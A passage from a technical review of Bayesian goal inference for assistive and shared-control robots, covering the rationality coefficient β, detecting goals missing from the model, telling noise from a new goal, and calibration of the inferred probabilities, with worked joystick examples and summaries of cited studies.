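Multiplying these probabilities over the ten inputs gives 0.00034, whatever order the inputs came in. This is 14 times the cup's likelihood, and the posterior for the unknown goal is now 0.93. Even if its prior is only 10%, with the rest split between the cup and the bowl, the posterior reaches 0.76. The unknown goal doesn't win automatically, because it predicts inputs less well while it is still learning their frequencies. If the person had given six lefts, three straights and one right, as the cup policy predicts, the cup's likelihood would have been seven times the unknown goal's.

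The posterior for an unknown goal therefore depends heavily on the prior and on how the designer describes the unknown. Bobu and colleagues had the same difficulty in a published version of this idea. Their robot learns from people who push its arm, and each push either follows from some objective on the robot's list or is "not explained". They model unexplained pushes as Gaussian noise around the robot's current plan. The robot never detects a missing objective if the Gaussian is too wide, because every push then gets too little probability for "not explained" to be the more probable reading, or if it is too narrow, because only the slightest pushes fall inside it. They had to set the width from labelled examples.

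### β as confidence in the model

The quadcopter system by Fisac and colleagues updates β from each step the person takes and widens its predictions when β falls. Between steps, it makes the probabilities of the β values slightly more equal, so that older evidence counts for less and confidence can recover. When there are several possible destinations, it keeps a probability for every combination of β and destination, and averages over all of them to predict where the person will go.

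Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the updated β with two fixed ones, 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating did no harm. When they walked around a spill that the robot didn't know about, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the robots with fixed values came closer to the person. In the last setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which the robot did not have as a goal. All three versions kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the people could not react to the quadcopter, as someone in the room might well do.

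A policy learned from recordings can be treated in the same way. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) does this for Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how a driver will steer and accelerate. Trajectron++ has no cost function. It outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the paper divides the variance of that distribution by β. This is equivalent to raising the Gaussian density to the power β and rescaling it, so β is the exponent from the cup example, applied to continuous actions.

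With a Gaussian, the refitted β even has a simple formula. If z is the number of standard deviations between an action and the policy's mean, the most likely value for a single control such as steering is

β̂ = 1 / (average of z²)

This is the cost-based estimate, tk/(2E), with half the sum of z² in place of the excess cost. The earlier steering policy for the cup has a mean of 30 degrees left and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A person who steers straight ahead is therefore six standard deviations from the mean at every step, and β̂ is 1/36, or about 0.03. So continuous steering reveals the plate far more clearly than three coarse inputs do, if the policy's standard deviation is right.

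Nakamura and Bansal keep probabilities for two values of β, 1 and a low one such as 0.03, and use the average. In one recorded scene, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane while a simulated self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second. Confidence falls as the turn begins, the set of places the driver might reach expands, and the car detects a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line. Without the confidence estimate, the car detects it only 10 metres before the line and crashes. In the other scene, a driver passes a stop sign too early, and the car detects the possible collision at 48 metres with the estimate and 6 metres without it. In both scenes, confidence recovers once the network's predictions match what the driver is doing. Two scenes are little evidence, especially as the researchers looked for cases that the network would predict badly and tuned the low value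 of β by hand on the same two. But they show that the method needs neither a cost function nor a list of goals.

How soon such a system can detect that its model is wrong depends on where the person is. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time in which a robot that considers only β = 0 and β = 1 could become 90% sure of β = 0. They simulated a pedestrian in a bookshop, where the robot's model predicted that the pedestrian would walk to the door. In the open space near the door, the robot could need as little as 0.9 seconds (two observations), because the pedestrian could walk directly away from the door. In a cramped corner it needed up to 2.7 seconds (six observations), because every available step was consistent with walking to the door or to other destinations. A robot that started with more confidence in its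 model took longer everywhere.

The same calculation shows why the plate is hard to detect. At β = 0, every input has a probability of one third. Each "right" is 3.3 times as probable under β = 0 as under the cup policy, so a machine that starts out considering both equally likely needs only two "right" inputs to become 90% sure of β = 0. Each "straight" is only 1.1 times as probable, so the machine needs 21 in a row, or 42 if it starts out 90% sure of the cup policy.

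### When the missing part is a feature

Sometimes the robot's list contains roughly the right kind of goal but leaves out something the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues studied this with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It kept a joint probability distribution over 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to show what they wanted.

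| What people aimed for | Known feature? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | correct objective, high β (10 of 12 people) | correct objective, β about 1 |
| keep the cup away from their body | no | no clear objective, low β | no clear objective, lower β still |
| the same, from another starting position | no | high β for avoiding the laptop, or low β throughout | low β, slightly favouring the laptop |
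| keep the cup close to the table | yes | several objectives possible | correct objective, fairly high β |

The first two rows show the hoped-for result. In the third, some people's paths happened to avoid the laptop as well as their own body, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. No measure of fit could have prevented this from those paths alone, because the wrong objective did explain them. Other people took a shorter path past the laptop, and their demonstrations showed that none of the known goals fit.

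The last row shows the opposite problem. The robot's cost function was lowest if the cup dropped to table height immediately and stayed there, but most people lowered it gradually, so a sensible demonstration looked noisy.

When people pushed the robot instead of giving full demonstrations, β̂ was again higher on average if the robot's model included the relevant feature. The robot can therefore learn less from a push as the probability that its model can explain the push falls, and nothing when that probability is zero. In a user study, this reduced the changes people had to undo.

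### Lists that grow

A robot could build its list of possible goals on the spot. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system that uses a camera to find all the objects a person might want, and reports that earlier methods frustrated users when the list was wrong. *GUIDER* (2026) computes probabilities for every feasible way of grasping what is in view. Both would put the plate on the list. But if the person wants to push the plate aside rather than pick it up, that goal would be missing from a list of grasps, and the probabilities would still sum to one over the listed candidates.

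*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* goes further by letting the robot learn skills as it works, and the robot's help with unfamiliar tasks improved over repeated attempts. A rival system in the same study kept spending time inferring goals that it could not learn to assist. Recognisers that train one policy per goal are less flexible. *GRAIL* lists novelty detection, a test for behaviour unlike anything in training, among the tools it would need to drop the closed goal set. A measure of absolute fit could serve as that test.

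### A noisy person or a new goal?

The main objection to all these measures is that a poor fit can have different causes. Zurek and colleagues concede that a very noisy operator with a known goal might look like someone with a new one. Bobu and colleagues cannot tell a missing objective from a wrong assumption about how people choose, since both lower β.

The running example shows how badly a threshold on β can fail. The table compares the person who wants the plate with one who wants the cup but has a severe tremor, and with one who wants the cup and steers perfectly. The last column uses the "unknown goal" that learns a habit. It averages the cup's likelihood over β = 0.5, 1 and 2 to allow for differences in skill.

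| Person | Left, straight, right | Refitted β, cup | Chi-square, cup | Odds of unknown goal against cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants the plate | 2, 8, 0 | 0.55 | 12.0 | 17 to 1 |
| wants the cup, tremor | 4, 3, 3 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 0.6 to 1 |
| wants the cup, perfect | 10, 0, 0 | infinite | 6.7 | 0.5 to 1 |

If the machine treated every β below 0.3 as a sign of a new goal, it would flag the person with the tremor and miss the one who wants the plate. If it used a chi-square above 6, the usual 5% limit, it would flag the person who wants the plate but also the perfect operator. Only the measure in the last column gets all three right, though only narrowly for the two who want the cup.

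A machine can distinguish a new goal from noise because noise scatters the inputs, whereas a new goal makes them consistent in a direction that the known policies don't favour. A noisy version of the cup policy with β = 0.55 would still produce nearly two rights in ten inputs, but the person who wants the plate gave none. No value of β brings the chi-square for the cup below about 9.8, so noise of this kind cannot explain the eight straights. Other kinds of noise might, since a joystick that sticks in the forward position would produce the same ten inputs from someone who wants the cup.

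More evidence can separate noisy behavior from an unknown goal. A record of the same person on tasks with known goals shows how noisy they usually are. If their refitted β is usually about 0.15, another 0.15 is little evidence of a new goal, but if it is usually 1, a value of 0.15 is a reason to suspect one. Watching for longer also helps once the policies depend on the arm's position. After the arm has passed the cup, a person with a tremor who wants the cup should start to turn back, while someone who wants the plate will carry on.

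The variety of demonstrations matters as much as their number. Bobu and colleagues argue that if the list of objectives is rich enough, some wrong objective will explain almost any single demonstration, and that only many different demonstrations can rule out all the wrong objectives. One approach to the plate from the side, where the plate and the cup lie in clearly different directions, would add more information than ten more approaches from the same starting point.

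A change of mind can also look like a missing goal. Five moves left followed by five moves right fit neither the cup policy nor the bowl policy as a whole, though each half fits one of them well. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) therefore keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, any of which might belong to the current goal. It infers a change only when no subset is consistent with any policy it knows. An unknown goal could also lead it to infer a change, so it would still have to check whether later actions fit a known goal.

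When a person's actions aren't enough to identify their goal, the machine can ask about it. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks when the information it expects from the answer outweighs the disruption of interrupting. One question would settle the goal of the person steering towards the plate, which is still uncertain after ten inputs.

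## What do the measures assume about rationality and noise?

Every likelihood in the earlier examples contains an assumption about how reliably people act on their goals. In the Boltzmann model, that assumption is a single number, β, which a designer fixes or a machine estimates. A policy learned from recordings of people may have no β, but it still reflects how noisy their actions were.

### Three readings of β

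Many papers call β a rationality coefficient, which suggests that it describes the person, but it can also reflect the input device and the quality of the machine's own model. A person with a high β nearly always picks the option that best serves their goal. A worn joystick can lower β by scattering the inputs of even a careful operator. A poor model can lower it too, so a low β can be a sign that the person's goal is missing from the model.

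Authors often combine these readings. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) list awkward interfaces, cognitive or physical impairments, obstacles and distractions as reasons an operator's inputs may look suboptimal, and use one β for all of them. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) introduce β as a measure of the person's rationality and add that it can also be read as confidence in the model.

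It is often impossible to distinguish these readings from behaviour alone. For example, suppose two people want the cup. One is a careless operator with a β of 0.55, who steers left, straight and right with probabilities 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The other follows the cup policy exactly but has a faulty joystick that replaces 40% of inputs with a random one, so the machine registers 0.49, 0.31 and 0.19. Starting from even odds, the machine would need about 3,000 inputs, on average, to reach 95% confidence about which of the two was steering. A precise operator with a good joystick could also produce the same frequencies if the designer had placed the cup too far to the left in the model.

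The next step depends on the cause of the errors. The careless operator may improve with practice, the joystick needs repair, and the misplaced cup will cause errors from only some starting positions. A designer needs evidence from outside the task to tell these causes apart.

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, collected such evidence for a sip-and-puff device, which a person operates by inhaling or exhaling through a tube. In their model, the person may misremember which signal produces the movement they want, or the device may register a different signal from the one they meant to give. Ten participants took a separate test for each kind of error. In one, they saw a picture of a movement and chose the matching signal. In the other, they saw an instruction such as "soft puff" and tried to produce that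 signal. The tests gave each person's error rates without any need to infer a goal.

The system then combined these error rates with a prediction of what the person would want to do next. When it was fairly certain that a signal was unintended, it blocked or corrected the signal. Blocking and correcting both reduced the time participants took to steer a simulated robot, as well as their workload and frustration. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024) tested the approach on a real seven-joint arm with people with spinal cord injuries. The method still needs a policy for the person's intended actions, so it removes the device's effect from β but leaves the other two readings mixed together.

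### How β changes confidence

In the running example, the odds for the cup after any sequence of inputs are

6^(β × (lefts − rights))

so doubling β has the same effect on the posterior as seeing every input twice.

| β | Probability of "left", cup | Probability of "left", bowl | Posterior for the cup after one left | Lefts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 18 |
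| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2 |

If a person's β is 0.5 but the machine assumes β = 2, it reports 0.97 confidence in the inferred goal after one move left, when the evidence justifies only 0.71.

The cup and the bowl are mirror images, so β changes the size of the lead but never which goal is ahead. With less symmetrical goals, it can change both. Suppose that for someone who wants a jug, left and straight are equally good and right is worse by 5. For someone who wants a tray, left is best and the other two inputs are each worse by 0.3. After one left, the jug leads with 55% if β is 1, because half of all jug-seekers would go left. If β is 5, the tray leads with 58%, because a very careful person who wanted the tray would rarely choose an input that was even 0.3 worse, and so would go left more than two thirds of the time.

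The result also depends on which options are listed. *LESS is More* (2020) criticises the Boltzmann model because adding several similar options on one side sharply lowers the probability of an option on the other side. If a designer replaced the "right" input with two buttons of equal cost, "gently right" and "sharply right", the odds after one left input would rise from 6 to 8.7, even though the person and their goal had not changed.

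### Consistent errors

The Boltzmann model treats deviations from the best plan as independent random errors. If someone makes a suboptimal choice today, the model gives that choice the same low probability tomorrow. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who has three routes to work and takes route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the goal and cost are known, the Boltzmann model still assigns a high probability to route B on the fifth day.

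Lowering β can reduce a machine's confidence in a wrong conclusion, but it can't turn consistent errors into evidence for the right goal. Suppose the joystick is mounted crookedly, so that an intended left registers as straight and an intended straight registers as right. A person who wants the cup intends six lefts, three straights and one right, but the machine registers six straights and four rights. With β = 1, the odds are 1,296 to 1 in favour of the bowl. With β = 0.1, the bowl still leads with 67%, and at β = 0 the actions provide no evidence about the goal. A negative β would put the cup ahead, but the machine would also infer the wrong goal for everyone who wanted the bowl.

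A policy learned from this person's own recordings solves the problem. With the crooked joystick, the person produces straight inputs 60% of the time and right inputs 40% of the time when they want the cup. When they want the bowl, they produce straight inputs 10% of the time and right inputs 90% of the time. Under these policies, the same ten inputs are about 1,820 times as likely if the person wants the cup as if they want the bowl.

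### What GRAIL learned from biased demonstrations

*GRAIL* applies this idea to goal recognition and learns each goal's policy with one of three methods. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is similar but also learns a reward that would explain the demonstrations.

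All three versions score a goal by the average squared distance between observed and predicted actions, as if every policy were a Gaussian with the same spread. The rule therefore doesn't account for the possibility that people act more precisely when pursuing some goals than others.

Squared error also works badly when there are two good ways to act. Suppose people reaching for a cup have to go around a box in front of it, and half steer 30 degrees left while half steer 30 degrees right. If the predicted action is the average, it points straight at the box, and each person's squared error is 900. A rival goal whose policy predicts 10 degrees left has an error of only 400 for people who pass on the left, so the measure favors that goal for them. A likelihood from a policy with two peaks would avoid this problem.

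The first tests used an agent on a 9-by-9 grid with up to six goals. Each goal had ten recorded paths, seven for training and three for testing. The baseline was GRAQL, the recogniser that learns a table of action values for each goal.

The biased condition had two goals, one in the northeast and one in the southeast. The agent always reached the first by going north and then east, and the second by going east and then south. Given 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about as well as guessing.

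The paper attributes GRAQL's failure to the assumption that people act optimally, but the layout of the grid suggests another cause as well. The agent starts halfway between the two goals in the north–south direction, so a first step north leads away from the southeastern goal. A recogniser that compared path costs would identify the northeastern goal at once, and would fail to distinguish the goals only when the agent went east. GRAQL had mostly trained on routes that begin by going east, so its tables were probably unreliable for the northern route. The test shows that demonstrations help, but it does not show that every method that assumes optimal behaviour would do as badly.

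The other two conditions used shortest paths, one unmodified and one with pointless left and right turns inserted before each action. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

| Paths | Goals | Share seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| clean | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| clean | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
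| clean | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| with extra turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| with extra turns | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| with extra turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| with extra turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAQL does best with two goals and little evidence, while GRAIL does best with six goals and extra turns. The largest gap, 0.84 against 0.57, is less certain than it looks because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.71 to 0.96 and 0.38 to 0.76). The extra turns are more like a habit than noise. They appear before every action in both the training and test paths, so a policy that copies behaviour can learn them.

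In the robot arm tests, a simulated arm reached for one of four targets and the recognisers saw only 2% of each movement. The researchers added truly random noise, either Gaussian or uniform, to the actions and compared GRAIL with DRACO, which trains a policy network for each goal by reinforcement learning. The behavioural cloning version of GRAIL did best at every noise level, with F1 scores up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's. The paper contradicts itself about movements without noise. Its introduction says that GRAIL matched DRACO or did slightly worse, but its results section says that every version of GRAIL did better.

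The main limit is that the same hand-written rule or trained controller produced both the demonstrations and the observed paths, so the observed agent always had the demonstrator's habits. A policy trained on one person with a crooked joystick would not help with someone whose joystick is straight. Training also took seven demonstrations per goal on the grid and 150 for the arm, and someone has to label each one with its goal. GRAIL returns the best goal but no probability, and the paper leaves calibrated scores to future work.

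### Fitting β to a person or a place

If people differ mainly in how noisy they are, a designer can keep the cost function and fit only β, which takes far less data than fitting a whole policy. Jain and Argall's system infers which object a person is steering a robot arm towards. For each goal, it measures the angle between the joystick input and the direction an automatic controller would choose. The probability of the input falls exponentially with that angle, at a rate set by β. They chose β = 0.045 because it gave the best goal predictions in a pilot experiment. The value is small because it multiplies an angle. If the angle is in degrees, an input at right angles to the controller's direction is 1.7% as probable as one that matches it.

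A β chosen in this way absorbs everything that makes inputs less informative than the formula implies, including dependence between successive joystick readings. Jain and Argall used the same β for all twelve participants, none of whom had a motor impairment, and left individual values to later work. Jain (2019) fitted individual values in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*. The participants in that work included people with motor impairments and used either a joystick or a sip-and-puff device. Jain reports that a person's own β modelled their actions better than values fitted to other participants.

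The person with a tremor in the earlier example gave four lefts, three straights and three rights. For these inputs, the standard β of 1 gives the cup a posterior of 0.86, while the person's own β of 0.15 gives 0.57. The lower confidence is right because this person's inputs carry less information, but using the individual β doesn't help the machine find the goal any sooner.

One person's noise can also vary from place to place. An operator may be precise in open space and clumsy near the edge of the table. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state, so that the probability of a path is proportional to

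exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s))

With a β of 2 in open space and 0.5 near the edge, a left would multiply the odds for the cup by 36 in open space but by only 2.4 near the edge. However, β(s) and the cost appear only as a product. A state with a cost of 1 and a β of 2 has the same effect as one with a cost of 2 and a β of 1, so no amount of data from one person can show whether they were careful there or disliked being there. Lerner proposes to separate the two by fitting several people at once, assuming that they share a cost and differ only in β(s). Lerner recovered known values from simulated agents in a small grid but did not run the planned comparisons on human data.

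### Inferring β together with the goal

A machine can also infer β from the same actions it uses to infer the goal. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter does this by keeping a probability for every combination of goal and β. The probability of a goal is then the sum of its joint probabilities with each value of β.

In the running example, suppose the machine starts with equal probabilities for β = 0.5, 1 and 2. After one left, the posterior for the cup is 0.86, the same as with β fixed at 1. After four lefts, the odds for the cup are 373 to 1, compared with 1,296 to 1 when β is fixed. The odds are lower because the person might want the bowl but be clumsy (β = 0.5), in which case four lefts are unlikely but still plausible.

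Predicting a person's movements in this way is slow because the computation covers every place the person might reach. Lu and colleagues speed it up by sampling 8,192 combinations of β and goal according to their current probabilities. Their program simulates a walk for each combination in parallel on a graphics processor and counts where the walks end up. Predicting ten steps ahead for one person took 0.008 seconds, about 300 times faster than a simple version on an ordinary processor.

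Lu and colleagues tested the system on a wheeled robot patrolling a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, with up to five people walking between goals. The system used five values of β and up to 21 goals, and reset a person's probabilities to equal after they left a goal. The robot moved at 0.7 metres per second on average with one planner and at up to 1.1 with another. Lu and colleagues blame some near misses on tracking errors and on mismatches between the model and the people. Some predicted walks passed through obstacles, and people changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not allow for. The tests measured speed, not the accuracy of the inferred goals or of β.

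Joint inference helps only if one of the listed values of β describes the person reasonably well. With the crooked joystick, the bowl is the most probable goal for every positive value of β, so it is still the most probable after averaging over them.

### Learning a person's habits during the task

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the Boltzmann formula but apply it to whole policies instead of paths or single actions. The probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the expected total reward from following π. This assumes that a person has settled on one fairly good way of acting and sticks to it. Each action gives evidence about which policy they have, and so helps to predict their next action.

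A version with two policies shows the effect. Suppose nine in ten people who want the cup follow the usual cup policy, while one in ten habitually goes straight first, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. After three straights, the probability that the person has this habit rises from 10% to 68%, and the probability of a fourth straight rises to 64%. Under a single fixed cup policy, the probability of a fourth straight would still be 30%.

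The full set of policies is too large to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan use a neural network that takes the state and a random vector as inputs. Each value of the vector gives a different policy. They train the network to produce policies that are varied and good at the task, which requires no human data if the reward is known. During the task, the machine infers which vectors fit the person's actions.

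Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The method predicted people's actions much better than the Boltzmann model and about as well as a policy cloned from a large amount of human data, even though it adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes. However, the players' objective was known. If the goal were unknown, the machine would have to average over policies separately for each candidate goal, which they suggested but did not test. Averaging would probably make the machine less confident, because a habit could then explain actions that would count against a goal if the policy were fixed.

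Some consistent errors come from false beliefs. A person who misunderstands how the arm responds to the joystick may steer in a way that would make sense if the arm worked as they think it does. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* infers such beliefs from behaviour instead of assuming that people are close to optimal in the real world.

### What human observers assume

People's judgements about goals can also guide what a likelihood should contain. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes an experiment by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which people saw a movement head directly to a place they might not have considered as a goal. They inferred a new goal there, giving more weight to the efficiency of the movement than to their earlier list of goals.

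In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) studied how people infer someone's goal from their actions, how long they pause, and whether the goal is achievable. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. One hundred people first tried to solve puzzles, some of which were impossible. They then saw another player's moves and rated which of two targets that player was aiming for. The analysis covers 95 of the participants.

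Before seeing any move, people chose the achievable target 61% of the time when the other target was impossible. Difficulty seems to explain this better than impossibility. A simple formula that gives easier targets a higher prior, and treats an impossible target as a very hard one, correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings.

A single informative move changed confidence much more than a pause did. Average confidence in the achievable target started at 0.56, rose to 0.81 if the player moved towards it and fell to 0.24 if the player moved towards the impossible one. When one target was easy and the moves suited both, confidence in the easy target rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after a short pause but only to 0.75 after a long one. When the targets differed because one required a choice between two routes, pauses made almost no difference.

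The study also compared ways of calculating the likelihood. Ramírez and Geffner's method, which assumes that the player works out a complete plan in advance, matched people's ratings much less closely than a method that simulates a player who looks a few moves ahead and sometimes gets stuck. Adding pauses to the likelihood improved the match for puzzles with one easy target but not overall. So people seem to expect limited planning, which a β applied to the costs of perfect plans does not describe. A perfect planner also gives an impossible target an infinite cost, so no positive β can make any action towards it probable. These results concern what observers believe about a player in a puzzle, and perhaps a machine should not copy those beliefs where they are wrong.

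### Can behaviour reveal both the goal and the errors?

Each remedy above adds something to the observed actions, whether separate tests, labelled demonstrations, a shared cost or a restricted set of policies. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such addition is unavoidable.

A person can be modelled as a combination of a reward, which represents what they want, and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. The person may be perfectly rational and want only to take the actions they take. They may be anti-rational, always choosing the worst action for their goals, and have the opposite of that reward. Or they may act out of pure habit, with a planner that ignores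 the reward. Even knowing what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any of these.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Each of the three odd explanations adds only a few lines to a program that describes the person's policy, so none can be much more complex than the simplest possible explanation. A realistic explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify both human wishes and human biases, which is more information than the policy contains.

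One reply is that nobody searches through all possible planners. For example, requiring β to be positive excludes the anti-rational explanation. This requirement matters in the running example. At β = −1, someone who wants the bowl chooses left, straight and right with probabilities 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, which is close to the cup policy. If the machine assigned equal prior probability to β = 1 and β = −1, observing one left would give the cup a posterior of 0.48. But the main point still holds, because the requirement comes from the designer's view of people and not from the data. Lerner's assumption that several people share a cost function also comes from the designer's view.

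Another reply is that describing a person's wishes and biases may be the shortest way to write down their policy. The realistic explanation would then be about as simple as the odd ones. That would weaken the claim that simplicity favours the wrong explanation, but simplicity would still give no clear reason to choose the right one.

The argument is weaker when the candidate goals are given and the machine has labelled demonstrations of each. To recognise that the cup is the goal, the machine needs only the probability of each action given that goal, which it can learn directly from the demonstrations. It doesn't have to determine whether a drift to the right is a preference or a mistake. This works as long as the labels are correct and the person behaves as they did in the demonstrations.

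The same problem arises when the machine adds a goal that nobody has demonstrated, such as the plate, because it has to decide which parts of the person's behaviour will carry over. Drift caused by a crooked joystick will, but a habit of approaching the cup from the handle side won't. The distinction also matters once the machine starts to help. Even if it is certain that the goal is the cup, it should correct a slip but leave a preferred route alone.

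## Are the stated probabilities calibrated?

A machine is calibrated if, for example, the goals it gives a probability of 0.86 are right 86% of the time. The machine in the running example is calibrated if people choose inputs with exactly the probabilities in the two policies and want the cup and the bowl equally often. Real policies are less accurate, so someone has to compare the machine's probabilities with what people wanted.

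### Measuring calibration

Testers usually check calibration with a reliability table, which groups the machine's predictions by the probability of the leading goal and shows how often that goal was right in each group. Suppose the machine assumes β = 1, but the people at the controls have β = 0.5, and each trial consists of a single input.

| Input | Share of trials | Probability of the leading goal | How often it is right |
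|---|---|---|---|
| left or right | 67% | 0.86 | 71% |
| straight | 33% | 0.50 | 50% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by each row's share of the trials. Here it is 0.67 × (0.86 − 0.71) + 0.33 × 0, or about 0.10.

Measuring accuracy would not reveal this error. The leading goal is right in 64% of the trials, and it would be right just as often if the machine assumed β = 2 and gave that goal a probability of 0.97 after a left.

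A low ECE isn't enough either. A machine that always gives the cup and the bowl 0.5 each has an ECE of zero if people want them equally often, but it is useless for telling which one a person wants. The *Brier score* penalises this. It adds up, over all goals, the squared difference between the goal's probability and the outcome (1 for the true goal, 0 for the others). It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.5, while a calibrated 0.86 scores 0.24 on average. But a high Brier score can come from poor calibration or from weak evidence, and the score alone doesn't show which.

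Confident errors are the most dangerous for an assistant, so some researchers also count how often a wrong goal gets a probability above a high threshold.

Calibration is hardest early in a movement, when the path still suits several goals, as with the pedestrian at the intersection. Accuracy does not penalise a recogniser that picks one goal anyway and happens to be correct. A table that combines all stages of the movement can hide this early overconfidence. If goals given a probability of 0.9 are right 80% of the time early on and 100% of the time later, an equal mix is right 90% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. *ICMAPE* (2026), which concerns exploring agents and not people's goals, pools its predictions in this way over 10,000 trajectories. No row of its ten-row table is off by more than 0.02, but more than half of the entries are probabilities below 0.1.

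When several goals are still plausible, a tester can also check whether the true one is among the top few. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) defines an ECE for these top few candidates as a set, and uses the average confidence of the listed actions as the confidence in the set. If the probabilities of all candidates sum to one, adding the listed probabilities would make more sense than averaging them. For example, if the cup and the bowl each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that the goal is one of the two is 1, but the average is 0.5.

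### One push counted five times

A joystick program may read the stick many times a second. Suppose a person decides once to push left and holds the stick there for five samples. If the program treats the samples as independent, it multiplies the odds for the cup by six each time, so they rise to 6⁵, or 7,776 to 1, and the posterior is 0.9999. But someone who wanted the bowl and pushed left by mistake would also have held the stick there for five samples. The samples reflect only one decision, so the odds should be 6 to 1, which means the cup is the wrong goal one time in seven.

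This way of counting is common. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) multiplies the likelihoods from every step, assuming that each observation is independent of the earlier ones given the goal. It also treats the operator's gaze and motion commands as independent of each other, although someone who has just decided to reach for a cup will probably both look at it and steer towards it. The paper adds a smoothing factor to make the result less sensitive to noise.

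One remedy is to count decisions instead of samples, for example by updating only when the input changes. That gives the correct odds of 6 to 1 if the person never reconsiders while holding the stick. If they do reconsider, continuing to hold it is weak evidence of their goal. Suppose the person keeps the old input with probability 0.8 at each sample and otherwise chooses again from the policy. The probability of another "left" is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if they want the cup and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if they want the bowl. Four such samples raise the odds only from 6 to 1 to about 9.5 to 1. But the designer has to know how often people reconsider, and smooth steering has no clear boundaries between decisions.

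Tempering is simpler. The machine raises each sample's likelihood to a power below one, here 1/5, so that five samples count as one. The drawback is that the same exponent applies to everyone. If a person makes five separate left pushes, each one sample long, the evidence is worth 7,776 to 1, but the tempered odds are still 6 to 1.

Other systems discount old evidence. *Flash* (2022), which predicts where drivers are going, has a "forgetting" step that balances recent evidence against past evidence. This helps when goals change, but it only partly corrects for counting repeated samples as new evidence. If the machine raises the old odds to the power 0.8 before each update, the five samples of one push still produce odds of about 410 to 1.

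The remaining approach leaves the likelihood alone and corrects the probabilities afterwards, using people whose goals are known and whose data wasn't used to build the model. *Isotonic regression* does this with a step function that never decreases. If every push lasted five samples, it would learn to replace 0.9999 with 0.86. But it gives the same corrected value to any two situations the machine rated equally probable, such as one push held for five samples and five separate pushes, which both come out at 0.9999.

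Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering*, tested such corrections on recordings of motorway drivers. Their system predicts whether a driver will keep to the lane or move left or right within the next four seconds. It updates the probabilities 25 times a second, assuming that each frame depends only on the driver's current intention, which they concede is only approximately true. For two ways of modelling the likelihood, the table shows the ECE for "will change lane" and the accuracy.

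| Likelihood model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, isotonic | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixture of Gaussians | 0.093 | 0.036 | 89.8% | 89.4% |
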